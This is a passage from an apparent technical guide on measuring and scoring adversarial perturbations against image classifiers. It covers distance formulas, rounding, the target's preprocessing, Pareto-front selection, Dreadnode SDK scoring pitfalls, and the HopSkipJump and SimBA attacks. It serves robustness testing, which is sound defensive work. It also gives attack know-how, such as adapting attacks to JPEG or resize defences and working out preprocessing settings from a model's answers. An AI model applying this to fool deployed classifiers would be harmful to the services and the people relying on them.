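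A *range-normalised* distance adds one more step, which is to divide the differences by the width of the pixel scale. The result is the same whether the pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. In the source code of Perceptron, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n\,(\text{max} - \text{min})^2}$$

where max and min are the ends of the pixel scale. The range has to be squared because the differences are. To get L2 on the 0–1 scale from this number, multiply by $n$ and take the square root. The koala's L2 of 1,000.07 would appear in Perceptron as 1.02e-04, or about 0.0001. Perceptron's L0 needs no scaling, and it counts colour values, not pixels.

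A library can change its distance formula between versions. Foolbox version 2 offered mean squared error but no plain L2. Version 3 has plain L2 and doesn't divide it by the pixel range. The koala's distance would be about 0.0001 in version 2 and either 3.92 or 1,000.07 in version 3, depending on the pixel scale. A threshold copied from old code would therefore be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands or more.

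For one image, all four formulas rank candidates in the same order, because each increases with the sum of squares. For several images, converting before averaging can give a different result from converting afterward. If two attacked images have L2 distances of 1 and 3, the mean distance is 2, but converting their average squared error back to L2 gives √5, or about 2.24. Anyone who wants a mean L2 from a table of squared errors has to convert each image's result before averaging.

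When the documentation doesn't settle the formula, one test pair does. Make a black 10 × 10 grey image and a copy in which 25 of the 100 pixels have the value 102, which is 0.4 on the 0–1 scale. Every common formula gives a different answer:

| Formula | Scale 0–1 | Scale 0–255 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 25 | 25 |
| L1 | 10 | 2,550 |
| L2 | 2 | 510 |
| Squared L2 | 4 | 260,100 |
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 2,601 |
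| RMS | 0.2 | 51 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | 102 |

A result of 3.46 means the software computes L2 on the 0–1 scale but has converted the grey image to colour, which triples the number of values and multiplies L2 by √3.

### When the attack ignores the requested distance

An attack may have tried to minimise a different distance from the one in its log, even if the logged distance was computed correctly. In issue 494 of the Foolbox bug tracker, a user of Foolbox 2 reported running HopSkipJump on handwritten digits with the distance set to L-infinity and finding that the attack's internal `constraint` setting was still "l2". A maintainer confirmed the fault and traced it to a line that read the default distance instead of the one the user had chosen.

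The rest of the library received the right setting, so the reported figure was probably a true L-infinity distance, but the search had minimized L2 distance. Suppose two candidates fool a classifier of 100-value images. One changes a single value by 0.3, and the other changes every value by 0.05. The first has the smaller L2 distance, 0.3 against 0.5, so the faulty attack would choose it and report an L-infinity distance of 0.3. The second has an L-infinity distance of only 0.05, so the model would look six times as robust as it is.

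A tester can check for this fault by running the attack twice from the same random seed, once for L2 and once for L-infinity. If the two runs produce identical candidates, the attack is probably ignoring the setting. Recomputing the distance from the saved image would not reveal the fault, because the reported number is right for that image. An attack can also use the wrong norm without any bug if the tester leaves the setting out. In HEART, an extension of ART, HopSkipJump's `norm` defaults to 2, so a tester who wants L-infinity has to set it.

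### Which version of the picture to measure

A candidate changes several times before it reaches the classifier. The attack clips its values to the valid range, the file format rounds them, and the target may resize or crop the picture. As with the blur in the previous section, the version to measure is usually the file the attacker submits, after clipping, rounding and any compression on the attacker's side but before the target's processing.

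A distance measured before clipping may be too high. If the original value is 0.98 and the attack adds 0.05, clipping reduces the sum from 1.03 to 1, so the real change is 0.02. Because the original is already within the allowed range, clipping can only shrink a difference or leave it unchanged.

Rounding can increase or decrease the distance. A budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a candidate that changes every value by the full budget ends up 8 levels away after rounding, or 0.0314, which is over budget. Choosing a budget that is a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, avoids this.

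L0 is especially sensitive to tiny changes, because a value that differs by a millionth counts as changed. If a search added tiny noise to every value, the L0 distance would equal the size of the image, but most of those changes would disappear in the saved file.

### What rounding does to a small perturbation

Carlini and Wagner let their attacks set pixels to any value between 0 and 1, then rounded each pixel to the nearest level. Rounding slightly weakened the result. When an attack stopped working, they changed one pixel at a time until it worked again, and this repair never failed. Their published success rates are for the rounded images.

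Many later researchers left this step out. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, looked at 25 papers from 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 22 (88%) proposed attacks whose output was not a valid digital image. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to a confused threat model. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can feed it any numbers, but still has to fool the real one with a file. They also remark that a defender could block most of these attacks just by checking whether the input values are whole levels.

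They also calculated what rounding does to the distance. For a large perturbation, the rounding error in each value behaves like random noise between −½ and ½ of a level, with an average square of 1/12. If $\rho$ is the L2 distance in levels before rounding, the expected squared distance afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}(D^2) = \rho^2 + \frac{n}{12}$$

For the koala, this would raise the distance only from 1,000 to about 1,006.

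The formula fails for small perturbations because most changes are less than half a level and rounding removes them. Bonnet and colleagues modelled the perturbation as pointing in a random direction and found that, for 299 × 299 colour images, rounding reduces the distance on average when the mean squared change is below 0.08. That is an RMS change of 0.28 levels, or an L2 distance of 0.57 on the 0–1 scale. If Dreadnode's stopping distance of 0.05 is plain L2, a perturbation of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image would change each value by 0.03 levels, and rounding would erase it completely when the file is saved.

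Rounding to whole levels has its most extreme effect on the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, because the attack changes every value by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 levels, rounding restores the original. If it is 0.6, rounding increases every change to a full level and makes the distance 1.67 times as large.

Bonnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Against ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, rounding ruined all four attacks they compared. They then replaced plain rounding with a method that rounds each value up or down by balancing the added distance against the effect on the classifier's error, estimated from the gradient. This restored nearly all of the lost success. In one example, a photograph of a baseball had an RMS change of 0.31 levels after plain rounding, and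 ResNet-50 labelled it correctly. With the new method, the change was 0.51 levels and ResNet-50 labelled it "golf ball".

Rounding can undo an attack even when the perturbation is large. Bonnet and colleagues attacked the same baseball picture on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. After plain rounding, the RMS change was 9.84 levels, but the network still labelled the picture correctly. Rounding barely affects a distance of that size, so measuring the distance again would not reveal the failure. The attack had probably stopped just past the point where the label changes, so a slight disturbance was enough to undo it.

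*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) made the same distinction between the two kinds of image a year earlier. It treats a practical classifier as two parts, a converter that turns whole levels into real numbers and a network that classifies the result. An image made by attacking the network alone has to be converted back to whole levels before it can be used on the whole system. *DMS* (2024) uses gradients to choose how to turn each fractional value into a whole one, then applies a second step to images on which the attack still fails.

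Both gradient methods need access to the model's internals. In a black-box test, it is easier to round every candidate before sending it to the target, so that the search counts only successes that work with rounded values. This matters for endpoints that accept lists of numbers, as Dreadnode's do, because they pass fractional values to the model without rounding them. If the deployed service takes image files, an example that succeeded with fractional values may fail there.

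Displaying the picture on screen does not replace this check. In the koala demonstration, the script cuts off the decimals to show the image but uses the full values to measure the distance and check the label, so the picture on screen differs slightly from the one that fooled the classifier.

### The target's own resizing, cropping and compression

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested how much a target's preprocessing affects the distances that attacks find. They attacked a ResNet-18 with several kinds of preprocessing and measured L2 distance on the image as submitted. The table gives the mean distances for untargeted HopSkipJump, first for the ordinary attack and then for a version adapted to the preprocessing.

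| Target's processing | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same resize, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The square-root rule from earlier in this section explains the first two increases. The ordinary attack changes the border even though cropping discards it. The submitted picture is 256/224, or 1.14, times as wide as the part the network uses, and 3.6 × 1.14 is 4.1, close to the measured 4.2. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about 5% of the pixels. The ratio of widths is 4.57, and 3.6 × 4.57 is 16.5, which matches the measured value. The adapted attack changes only the pixels that the network will receive.

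Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four original pixels. To change that average, the attacker has to change several pixels, so even the adapted attack needs a distance of 6.0.

How much the measured distance differs before and after resizing depends on the formula. With nearest-pixel resizing, an adapted attack has an L2 distance of 3.7 both before and after the resize, because it changed only pixels that the resize keeps. But its RMS change is 0.5 levels in the large picture and 2.4 in the small one.

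Dreadnode recommends JPEG compression and quantization (rounding to fewer levels) as defences that erase small perturbations. Both work well against the ordinary attack, raising the distance from 3.6 to more than 9. But the adapted attack needs a *smaller* change with JPEG compression than with no processing. One plausible reason is that coarse rounding can magnify a change. With 16 levels instead of 256, moving a value by one of the original levels can push it across a rounding boundary and shift the network's input by 17 of them.

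An attacker has to know the processing to adapt to it, but finding it out is not very hard. Sitawarin and colleagues worked out the processing settings of models hosted online using only the models' answers. This took an average of 52 queries for a crop, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for an unknown resize. Even with more queries, the ordinary attack did not match the adapted one.

Combining processing steps gave more protection. When the target resized, cropped and then compressed the picture, the adversarial examples from QEBA, a targeted attack, were a mean distance of 154 from their originals even after adaptation, compared with 19 without processing. Some of that increase comes from the larger input picture.

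Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, describe attacks in which a large image looks like the original but turns into a different picture when the target shrinks it. An attacker could hide the apple from the earlier sections inside a large photograph of the cat. The network would then receive an apple and label it correctly, although anyone looking at the submitted file would see a cat. The distance between the two small versions would be very large. A tester who measures the submitted file should therefore also save the network's version, if they have access to it, to see whether the attack exploited the classifier or the resizing.

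When the attacker applies JPEG compression, the distance measurement needs a baseline, as it did with the blur. The baseline is the distance between the original and a copy of the original saved at the same JPEG quality as the adversarial example.

### Checking the saved file

The following check takes two queries per image and catches most of the faults described above.

1. Save the candidate in the format that the attacker would submit. If the target accepts several formats, use PNG, which stores whole levels without further loss.
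2. Load the saved file again, along with the original. Don't reuse the array from the attack, which may still hold fractional values.
3. Confirm that both pictures have the same width, height and number of colour channels.
4. Measure L0, L2, L-infinity and the RMS change, and compare them with the attack's own figures.
5. Send the saved file to the target and check that it still gives the wrong label.
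6. Send the original through the same steps and check that the target still labels it correctly.

In Python, steps 2 to 4 look like this for 8-bit colour files:

```python
import numpy as np
from PIL import Image

def load(path):
    return np.asarray(Image.open(path).convert("RGB")).astype(float)

original, candidate = load("original.png"), load("candidate.png")
assert original.shape == candidate.shape

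delta = candidate - original
l0 = np.count_nonzero(delta)                # colour values, not pixels
l2 = np.sqrt((delta ** 2).sum()) / 255      # scale 0-1
linf = np.abs(delta).max() / 255            # scale 0-1
rms = np.sqrt((delta ** 2).mean())          # in levels
```

The shape check matters because NumPy, the library that does the arithmetic here, will sometimes subtract arrays of different shapes without raising an error. Ecosyste.ms' *Norm* lists a small command-line tool that computes L2 or L-infinity for two image files, which provides a way to check the result with separate code. Running the tool on the 10 × 10 test pair will show which scale it uses.

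If L2 differs slightly from the attack's figure and the target still mislabels the saved file, rounding is the likely cause, and the tester should report the distance of the saved file. If the figures differ by a factor of exactly 255, they probably use different pixel scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 255). If they differ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, one is probably an RMS distance. If the target labels the saved file correctly, the attack has not succeeded in that format, however small the distance. The tester can then continue the search with rounding switched on and repeat the check on the new file. The new distance will usually be somewhat larger.

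## Keeping success and distance as separate scores

Once the saved file has passed its checks, the tester has two results for each candidate: the label the classifier gave it and its distance from the original. It is better to keep these separate than to merge them into one number, because they measure different things and improving one tends to worsen the other.

Success and distance are each easy to perfect if the other doesn't count. For example, an attack might try to make a classifier label a photo of a cat "Granny Smith". The unchanged photo has a distance of zero but fails as an attack. An ordinary photo of an apple gets the label with high confidence, though it is far from the cat photo.

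If the developers retrain the classifier, the old confidence values become useless, but the distances still hold because they depend only on the two pictures. A tester who stored both can send the old candidates to the new model and replace only the confidence values.

### Five candidates

Suppose a search has tried the five candidates below on the cat classifier. The confidence is for the label "Granny Smith", and the classifier's label changes when it passes 0.5. The distance is L2 on the 0–1 scale, and A is the original.

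| Candidate | Confidence in the wrong label | L2 distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | Cat |
| B | 0.40 | 0.8 | Cat |
| C | 0.55 | 1.5 | Granny Smith |
| D | 0.93 | 3.9 | Granny Smith |
| E | 0.90 | 6.0 | Granny Smith |

From A to D, each gain in confidence comes with a larger distance. E is worse than D on both scores, with a lower confidence and a larger distance. In optimisation, one candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. D dominates E, and no other candidate in the table dominates another.

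The candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, B, C and D, form the *Pareto front*. Optuna, an open-source Python library for optimisation, defines the front in the same way. The original is always on it, since no altered picture can match its distance of zero. A candidate can therefore be on the front even if it fails as an attack, as A and B do here.

### What a weighted sum picks

The simplest way to merge the scores is to subtract the distance from the confidence after multiplying it by a weight, $w$:

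$$\text{score} = \text{confidence} - w \times \text{distance}$$

The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Candidate | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.3$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.02** |
| B | 0.32 | **0.16** | −0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.95 |
| D | **0.54** | −0.24 | −2.97 |
| E | 0.30 | −0.90 | −5.10 |

With a weight of 0.1, the winner is D, which fools the classifier. With 0.3, it is B, which the classifier still labels a cat, and with 1, it is the original. A tester who picks the closest candidate that changes the label gets C and doesn't need to choose a weight.

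The weighted sum can also pick C, but only if $w$ is between about 0.16 and 0.21. Nobody could know that range before seeing the candidates. If C's confidence were 0.51 instead of 0.55, no weight would pick it, although it would still be the closest candidate that fools the classifier. This is because, on a graph of confidence against distance, the straight line from B to D passes through 0.52 at C's distance of 1.5, and a candidate below that line scores worse than at least one of B and D at any weight.

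The weight also depends on the units. On the 0–255 scale every distance is 255 times larger, so D's score at $w = 0.1$ drops from 0.54 to about −98.5 and the original ranks first, even though the pictures and the classifier's answers haven't changed. To restore the old ranking, the tester would have to divide the weight by 255.

In the Dreadnode SDK, one argument to `to_numpy()` can cause this switch. According to Dreadnode's API reference, the method returns values from 0 to 1 by default, so the home-made scorer in the section on binding uses that scale. If the tester asks for `np.uint8`, the method returns values from 0 to 255.

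Changing the distance formula has a similar effect. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, D's L2 distance of 3.9 is an RMS change of only 0.01. At a weight of 1, replacing L2 with RMS changes the choice from the original to D.

### Setting a distance budget

Instead of weighting the distance, an attack can treat it as a *constraint* by rejecting any candidate whose distance exceeds a set budget. The search then looks for the highest confidence among the remaining candidates. With a budget of 2 it finds C, and with a budget of 4 or more it finds D. With a budget of 1 it finds B, which doesn't fool the classifier, so the attack fails at that budget.

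This suits a tester whose threat model already includes a distance budget, or who wants to compare several classifiers under the same limit. It matches the fixed-budget form of the attacker's problem.

Dreadnode recommends constraints for hard requirements and objectives for goals that the search can trade against each other. A raw distance probably won't work as a constraint, because the SDK discards, or *prunes*, the trials that fail, so the scorer has to report a pass or a fail. If the SDK follows the usual Python rule that any number except zero counts as true, a raw distance would reject the original and let everything else through. A safer scorer returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

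```python
@dn.scorer(name="within_budget")
def within_budget(candidate: dn.Image) -> float:
    delta = candidate.to_numpy() - cat_photo.to_numpy()
    return float((delta ** 2).sum() ** 0.5 <= 2.0)

constraints={"budget": within_budget.bind(dn.TaskInput("image"))}
```

The last line belongs in the attack's settings. A trial run with the original and one candidate clearly over budget will show whether the SDK prunes only the candidate.

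### Requiring success, then minimising distance

The search can also reverse the roles, requiring the candidate to fool the classifier and minimizing the distance, to find how small a change is enough. This is the rule that picked C, and it corresponds to the smallest-perturbation form.

Any search can use the requirement that a candidate fool the classifier to choose among finished trials. But enforcing it as a constraint during the run can leave the search with no results to learn from. A search that starts from the original begins with candidates that all fail, so the SDK would prune them all, including B, which was getting close to success. The constraint is better suited to attacks such as HopSkipJump, which start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong.

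### Carlini and Wagner's weight

Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum, distance plus $k \cdot g$, avoids most of the problems with weights because the penalty $g$ drops to zero or below once the classifier gives the target label.

For the five candidates, a simple version of $g$ is the amount by which the confidence falls short of 0.5, or zero if it doesn't. That gives 0.48 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for the other three. The lowest total wins:

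| $k$ | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.48** | 0.90 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.92 | **1.20** | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 3.84 | 1.60 | **1.5** | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 48 | 10.8 | **1.5** | 3.9 | 6.0 |

With any weight above 7, C wins. D never wins, because confidence beyond 0.5 doesn't improve its score and so can't offset the extra distance. In the earlier formula, D's surplus confidence did improve its score.

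The tester still has to find a large enough $k$, which Carlini and Wagner did by binary search. In the example, the search might start with the range 0 to 20 and try the midpoint, 10. This produces a candidate that fools the classifier, so 10 becomes the new upper end. The next midpoint, 5, fails and becomes the lower end. Then 7.5 works, 6.25 fails, and the range narrows toward 7.

If the attack always found the exact minimum, weights of 8 and 100 would both lead to C, so there would be no reason to look for the *smallest* weight that works. Carlini and Wagner's preference for the smallest one matters because real searches are less exact.

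Every step of the binary search depends on whether the label changed, and the weighted sum alone doesn't show that. A total of 1.5 could belong to C or to a candidate at distance 1.4 that narrowly fails to change the label. So even an attack that uses this well-known weighted sum has to record success separately. It also has to be rerun for every value of $k$, which is expensive when each query to the target costs money.

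### Keeping the whole front

A tester who hasn't settled on a budget or a weight can keep the whole Pareto front and decide later. In the example, the tester would pick B from the front for a budget of 1, C for 2 and D for 4. Going from C to D raises the confidence from 0.55 to 0.93 but makes the distance 2.6 times as large.

Fixstars' *Multi-objective optimization*, the documentation for a commercial optimisation library, compares keeping scores separate with combining them in a weighted sum. The library builds an approximate model of the scores to choose what to try next. With only the weighted sum, that model becomes specialised for those weights, so Fixstars recommends the sum when the weights are known in advance. The library can adjust the weights as it goes if it receives each score separately.

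The same limitation applies to attacks. A tester who logged both scores can re-rank the old trials with a new weight in seconds, but the search used the old weight and may never have tried the candidates that would score best under the new one.

When success is either yes or no, the front is much smaller. A and B both count as failures, and A has the smaller distance, so A dominates B. Likewise, C dominates D and E. Only the original and the closest successful candidate remain, so the choice is obvious.

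Extra scores make the front larger. One of Dreadnode's image attacks has a third objective, which the search minimizes: the target's score for how likely the picture is to be an attack. If that score were 0.7 for D and 0.2 for E, D would no longer dominate E, and all five candidates would be on the front. With many objectives, most trials can end up on the front, which then does little to narrow the choice.

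### How Dreadnode chooses a "best trial"

The example under "Weighted Objectives" in Dreadnode's scoring guide contains no weights. It gives each objective a direction, and Dreadnode says the search will find Pareto-optimal solutions, meaning candidates on the Pareto front.

After the run, however, the results object has a single `best_trial`, even though a front has no single best member. Dreadnode describes `best_trial` as the most successful trial "by score". Each trial has a `scores` dictionary with one value per objective and also a single `score`, but the guide to analysing results doesn't give the formula for calculating `score` from `scores`.

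Other software makes the step of picking a single winner explicit. Optuna's shortcut for reading the best trial's settings works only for studies with one objective. With several objectives, the user gets the Pareto front. NVIDIA documents a function, `pick_trial`, that reduces Optuna's front to one "best compromise". The user can choose the rule, such as a sum or a harmonic combination, and supply weights, so anyone reading the code can see which rule produced the winner.

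Dreadnode's *Optimization* does give a rule for `optimize_anything`, a different part of the SDK that improves texts such as prompts. If the tester's function returns only named scores, the SDK averages them. Averaging is a natural guess for image attacks too, though they may work differently. It would be a poor rule for the five candidates. A plain average of confidence and distance is highest for E, the one candidate that nobody should choose. If the SDK first negates the distance because its direction is "minimize", the average is half the score for $w = 1$, and the original scores highest.

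A tester can find out which rule applies by comparing `score` with `scores` on any finished trial. For D, the likely rules give these results:

| `trial.score` | Likely rule |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | The first objective only |
| 2.415 | A plain average |
| −1.485 | An average with the distance counted as negative |
| −2.97 | A sum with the distance counted as negative |

The image tutorial prints the best trial's score and then, in a comment, suggests saving that trial's image as "adversarial_image.png". Under either of the last two rules, that file could contain a nearly unchanged picture of the cat that the classifier still labels correctly.

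Dreadnode's sample code for reports has a related problem. It counts a trial as a success if its `score` is above 0.8, which is reasonable for a chatbot attack with one objective between 0 and 1. An image attack may instead average two objectives, confidence and distance. If distance is counted as negative, the average cannot exceed 0.5, so the success rate would always be zero. With a plain average, a candidate at a distance of 2 would count as a success even with zero confidence in the wrong label.

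The installed version may also accept only one objective. Dreadnode's *Studies & Samplers* explains that attacks run on a general search object, `Study`, and its example has one scoring function and one direction. *Custom search loops* repeats that example, but the API reference lists a `study` function that takes several objectives and a list of directions. With only one objective, the tester's function has to merge the scores, but it can still record the confidence and the distance under their own names with the SDK's `log_metric` function before returning the merged number.

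### Choosing the trial by hand

The tester can avoid the question by ignoring `best_trial` and applying the rule that picked C:

```python
finished = [t for t in results.trials if t.status == "finished"]
fooled = [t for t in finished
          if t.output["predictions"][0]["label"] == "Granny Smith"]
closest = min(fooled, key=lambda t: t.scores["l2_distance"], default=None)
```

If no trial fooled the classifier, `closest` is `None`, and the tester should report a failed attack instead of the nearest miss. The code assumes that the classifier lists its most likely label first. It checks the label instead of the confidence because 0.5 is a safe threshold only when there are two labels. With a thousand labels, the top label can be "Granny Smith" with a confidence of only 0.3 if every other label scores lower.

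Dreadnode's examples read scores with `t.scores.get("stealth", 0)`, which returns 0 if the score is missing. That default is sensible for a score that should be high, because the trial drops to the bottom of the list, but it is dangerous for a distance. Zero is the best possible distance, so a trial whose distance scorer failed would go to the top. The code above uses square brackets, which raise an error if the score is missing. Some examples in the documentation read the values from `objectives` rather than `scores`, so the name may need changing to match the installed version.

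### "Perturbation: minimal"

Dreadnode's overview of the SDK's components includes an image attack whose only objective is 1 if the label is no longer "cat" and 0 otherwise. At the end, the script prints "Perturbation: minimal (theta=0.05)", although it never measures a distance.

Theta is the size of one SimBA step, but the total change also depends on how many steps the search keeps and how many values each step alters. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, one kept step that changes a single value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.05. But the API reference describes SimBA's steps as random noise masks. If a mask shifts every value up or down by 0.05 at random, one kept step gives a distance of 19.4, and a hundred, the most this example allows, would give about 194 before clipping. The script would print the same line in all of these cases.

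The objective doesn't separate C, D and E either, because all three would score 1. The search therefore doesn't favor C, and it may well return E if E comes first.

The script's second fault is that it prints "Found adversarial example!" whenever a best trial exists, without checking that its score is 1. The stand-in classifier in the example always returns "cat", so no attack on it can succeed. If the SDK treats the highest-scoring finished trial as the best one even when its score is 0, the script will still print that message, list "cat" as both the original and the adversarial label, and describe the perturbation as minimal.

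To score success and distance separately, the tester adds the bound distance scorer as a second objective, checks that the label has changed, and prints the measured distance with its formula and scale.

### Is one number easier?

A single combined score is easier to sort by, and some searches need one to decide whether to keep a change, but the tester can still keep the separate results. The SDK's `Metric.from_many` function builds a composite metric by computing a weighted average, and stores the individual values alongside it.

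A merged score is hard to interpret without the individual values. At $w = 0.1$, C scores 0.40, but so does a candidate with a confidence of 0.45 and a distance of 0.5, which doesn't fool the classifier. The weight also needs a justification, because confidence and L2 distance have no natural common scale. A weight of 0.1 treats one unit of L2 distance as equivalent to 10 percentage points of confidence.

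If a ranking has to use one number, there is a formula that always puts successes first. Let $s$ be 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise, let $d$ be the L2 distance on the 0–1 scale, and let $n$ be the number of values in the picture:

$$\text{rank score} = s - \frac{d}{\sqrt{n} + 1}$$

The distance can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$, so the fraction is always below 1. Every success therefore has a positive score, and every failure has a score of zero or less. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, C gets 0.996, D 0.990 and E 0.985, while A gets 0 and B gets −0.002. The successes are in the right order, but their scores are so close that the tester has to print at least three decimals. The formula also can't guide a search from the original towards C, because it gives B a lower score than A.

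Separate scores make it easier to decide when to stop an attack, because the tester can set a condition on whichever score matters. Dreadnode's attack with three objectives stops when the confidence in the target label reaches 0.9. Of the five candidates, C already fools the classifier at a distance of 1.5, but the run would continue until it reached D at 3.9 or E at 6.0, whichever came first. If the condition were on the label instead, the run would stop at C.

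A tester may want a run to stop only when the label has changed *and* the distance is below 2. To do this, the tester can use the earlier `within_budget` constraint and make the changed label the only stop condition. The SDK prunes candidates that are over budget, so only a success within the budget should end the run. Using both requirements as stop conditions doesn't work, because Dreadnode ends the run as soon as any one stop condition is met. The distance condition would probably end it on the first trial, when the candidate is still almost identical to the original.

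A merged score can also stop tools from detecting that a search has stalled. Dreadnode's sample code for detecting a plateau starts with a best score of 0 and looks for higher scores. Subtracting the distance can easily make every merged score in a run negative. The function then never reports a plateau, and the accompanying graph of the best score so far stays at zero. Plotting the smallest distance among the successful trials avoids both problems and uses units that the tester can check against the pictures.

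## How search algorithms use the distance

The algorithm that proposes candidates determines whether an attack searches for ones closer to the original, so adding a distance scorer doesn't necessarily have that effect. Of the many such algorithms published for testing robustness, the six most relevant here treat distance in different ways.

| Algorithm | What it reads from the target | Role of distance in the published version |
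|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | The final label | The search minimises it while the label stays wrong |
| SimBA | Confidence values | The search ignores it, but the step size limits it |
| NES attack | Confidence values | A fixed limit, enforced after every step |
| Square Attack | Confidence values | A fixed limit, built into every candidate |
| ZOO | Confidence values | One term in the loss |

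### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed their attack for the smallest-perturbation problem. It works in rounds:

1. Find a starting picture with the wrong label. For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues mixed random noise into the original until the label changed. For targeted attacks, they used a real picture of the target class.
2. Use binary search to find the decision boundary on the straight line between this picture and the original, with one query per midpoint. Keep the end of the final stretch that has the wrong label.
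3. Send many copies of that picture, each moved a tiny distance in a random direction, and use the labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong label's territory.
4. Take a step in that direction. In round $t$, the step is the current distance divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If the label goes back to the correct one, halve the step until it is wrong again.
5. Return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 is an average of the random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$, each of length 1:

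$$v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + r u_b)\, u_b$$

Here $r$ is the small distance each copy moves, and $\phi$ is 1 if the copy gets the wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. The estimate therefore adds directions that keep the wrong label and subtracts those that restore the correct one. The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so most copies may fall on one side. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average of $\phi$ from each value of $\phi$.

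A picture with only two values shows why the distance falls. Each candidate can be written as its two differences from the original, in levels, and in this example the label is wrong whenever the first difference is above 3. The binary search has reached (3, 4), at an L2 distance of 5. The direction away from the correct label is (1, 0), so a step of 5 leads to (8, 4), which is 8.9 from the original. The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), where the distance is 3.35. The next round reduces it to 3.11, and the smallest possible distance is 3.

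The binary search keeps the wrongly labelled end, so the label is still wrong after every round. Each round reduces the distance by removing some of the change that runs along the boundary and doesn't help to cross it. On a curved boundary, the search can settle at a point that is closer to the original than its neighbours are but not the closest overall.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. The table gives median L2 distances on the 0–1 scale.

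| Queries | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted | Boundary Attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 | 36.86 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 | 31.95 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 2.71 |

The untargeted HopSkipJump distances correspond to RMS changes of 6.4, 1.5 and 0.55 levels for these 224 × 224 colour pictures. The 0.55-level change is small enough for rounding to matter, so the saved file needs checking.

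Step 3 uses most of the queries, with $100\sqrt{t}$ copies in round $t$. Five rounds take about 840 copies, plus about 26 queries for each binary search at the published precision. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows only about five rounds, and the distance at that point depends as much on the budget as on the model.

The *Boundary Attack*, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, is the forerunner of HopSkipJump. It also starts from a wrongly labelled picture, but it proposes random changes that bring the picture closer to the original and keeps those that leave the label wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its inefficiency to the rejected proposals, which use up queries without giving the search any information. HopSkipJump, by contrast, uses the copies that get the correct label as evidence about which direction to move in.

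A short run can overstate a classifier's robustness. On 28 × 28 digits, Chen and colleagues measured a median distance of 6.14 for the Boundary Attack after 1,000 queries and 1.50 after 20,000, so the shorter run would make the classifier look about four times as robust. Dreadnode's example of `boundary_evasion`, its version of the Boundary Attack, sets a limit of 500 queries.

#### HopSkipJump settings in the Dreadnode SDK

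Dreadnode uses 50 to 100 copies per estimate by default, while the published attack increases the number beyond that. If the setting works as described, Dreadnode's first step is also much shorter, at 0.01 of the distance instead of the full distance. The published results at 1,000 or 20,000 queries therefore can't be used to predict how well this version will perform. The Dreadnode tutorial allows 300 trials, which is enough for only three to six estimates if each copy counts as a trial.

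Rounding can also break the search. The published formula sets $r$ to the current distance divided by the number of values. At a distance of 10, that moves each value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by far less than a thousandth of a level. The section on computing the distance suggested rounding every candidate to whole levels before sending it in black-box tests. If the tester does that here, nearly all the copies become the same picture, and the search can't use their labels to find a direction.

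Raising Dreadnode's `theta` setting makes larger changes to the copies, but the default of 0.01 changes each pixel value by only about 0.07 levels at that distance. If the target accepts only image files, `theta` has to be high enough for the copies to receive different labels. Near a distance of 10, a `theta` of about 0.08 changes a typical pixel value by half a level.

### SimBA

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, which starts from the original and changes it along a fixed set of directions. The attack picks a direction at random and adds a step of size $s$ along it. If the confidence in the correct label falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction. A targeted attack instead keeps changes that raise the confidence in the target label. Each update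 takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, and the attack stops as soon as the label changes.

No distance appears in this rule, but the choice of directions limits how far the candidate can move. The directions are *orthonormal*, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack never uses a direction twice, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared distance after $T$ accepted steps:

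$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 = \underbrace{s^2 + s^2 + \dots + s^2}_{T \text{ terms}} = T s^2, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = s\sqrt{T}$$

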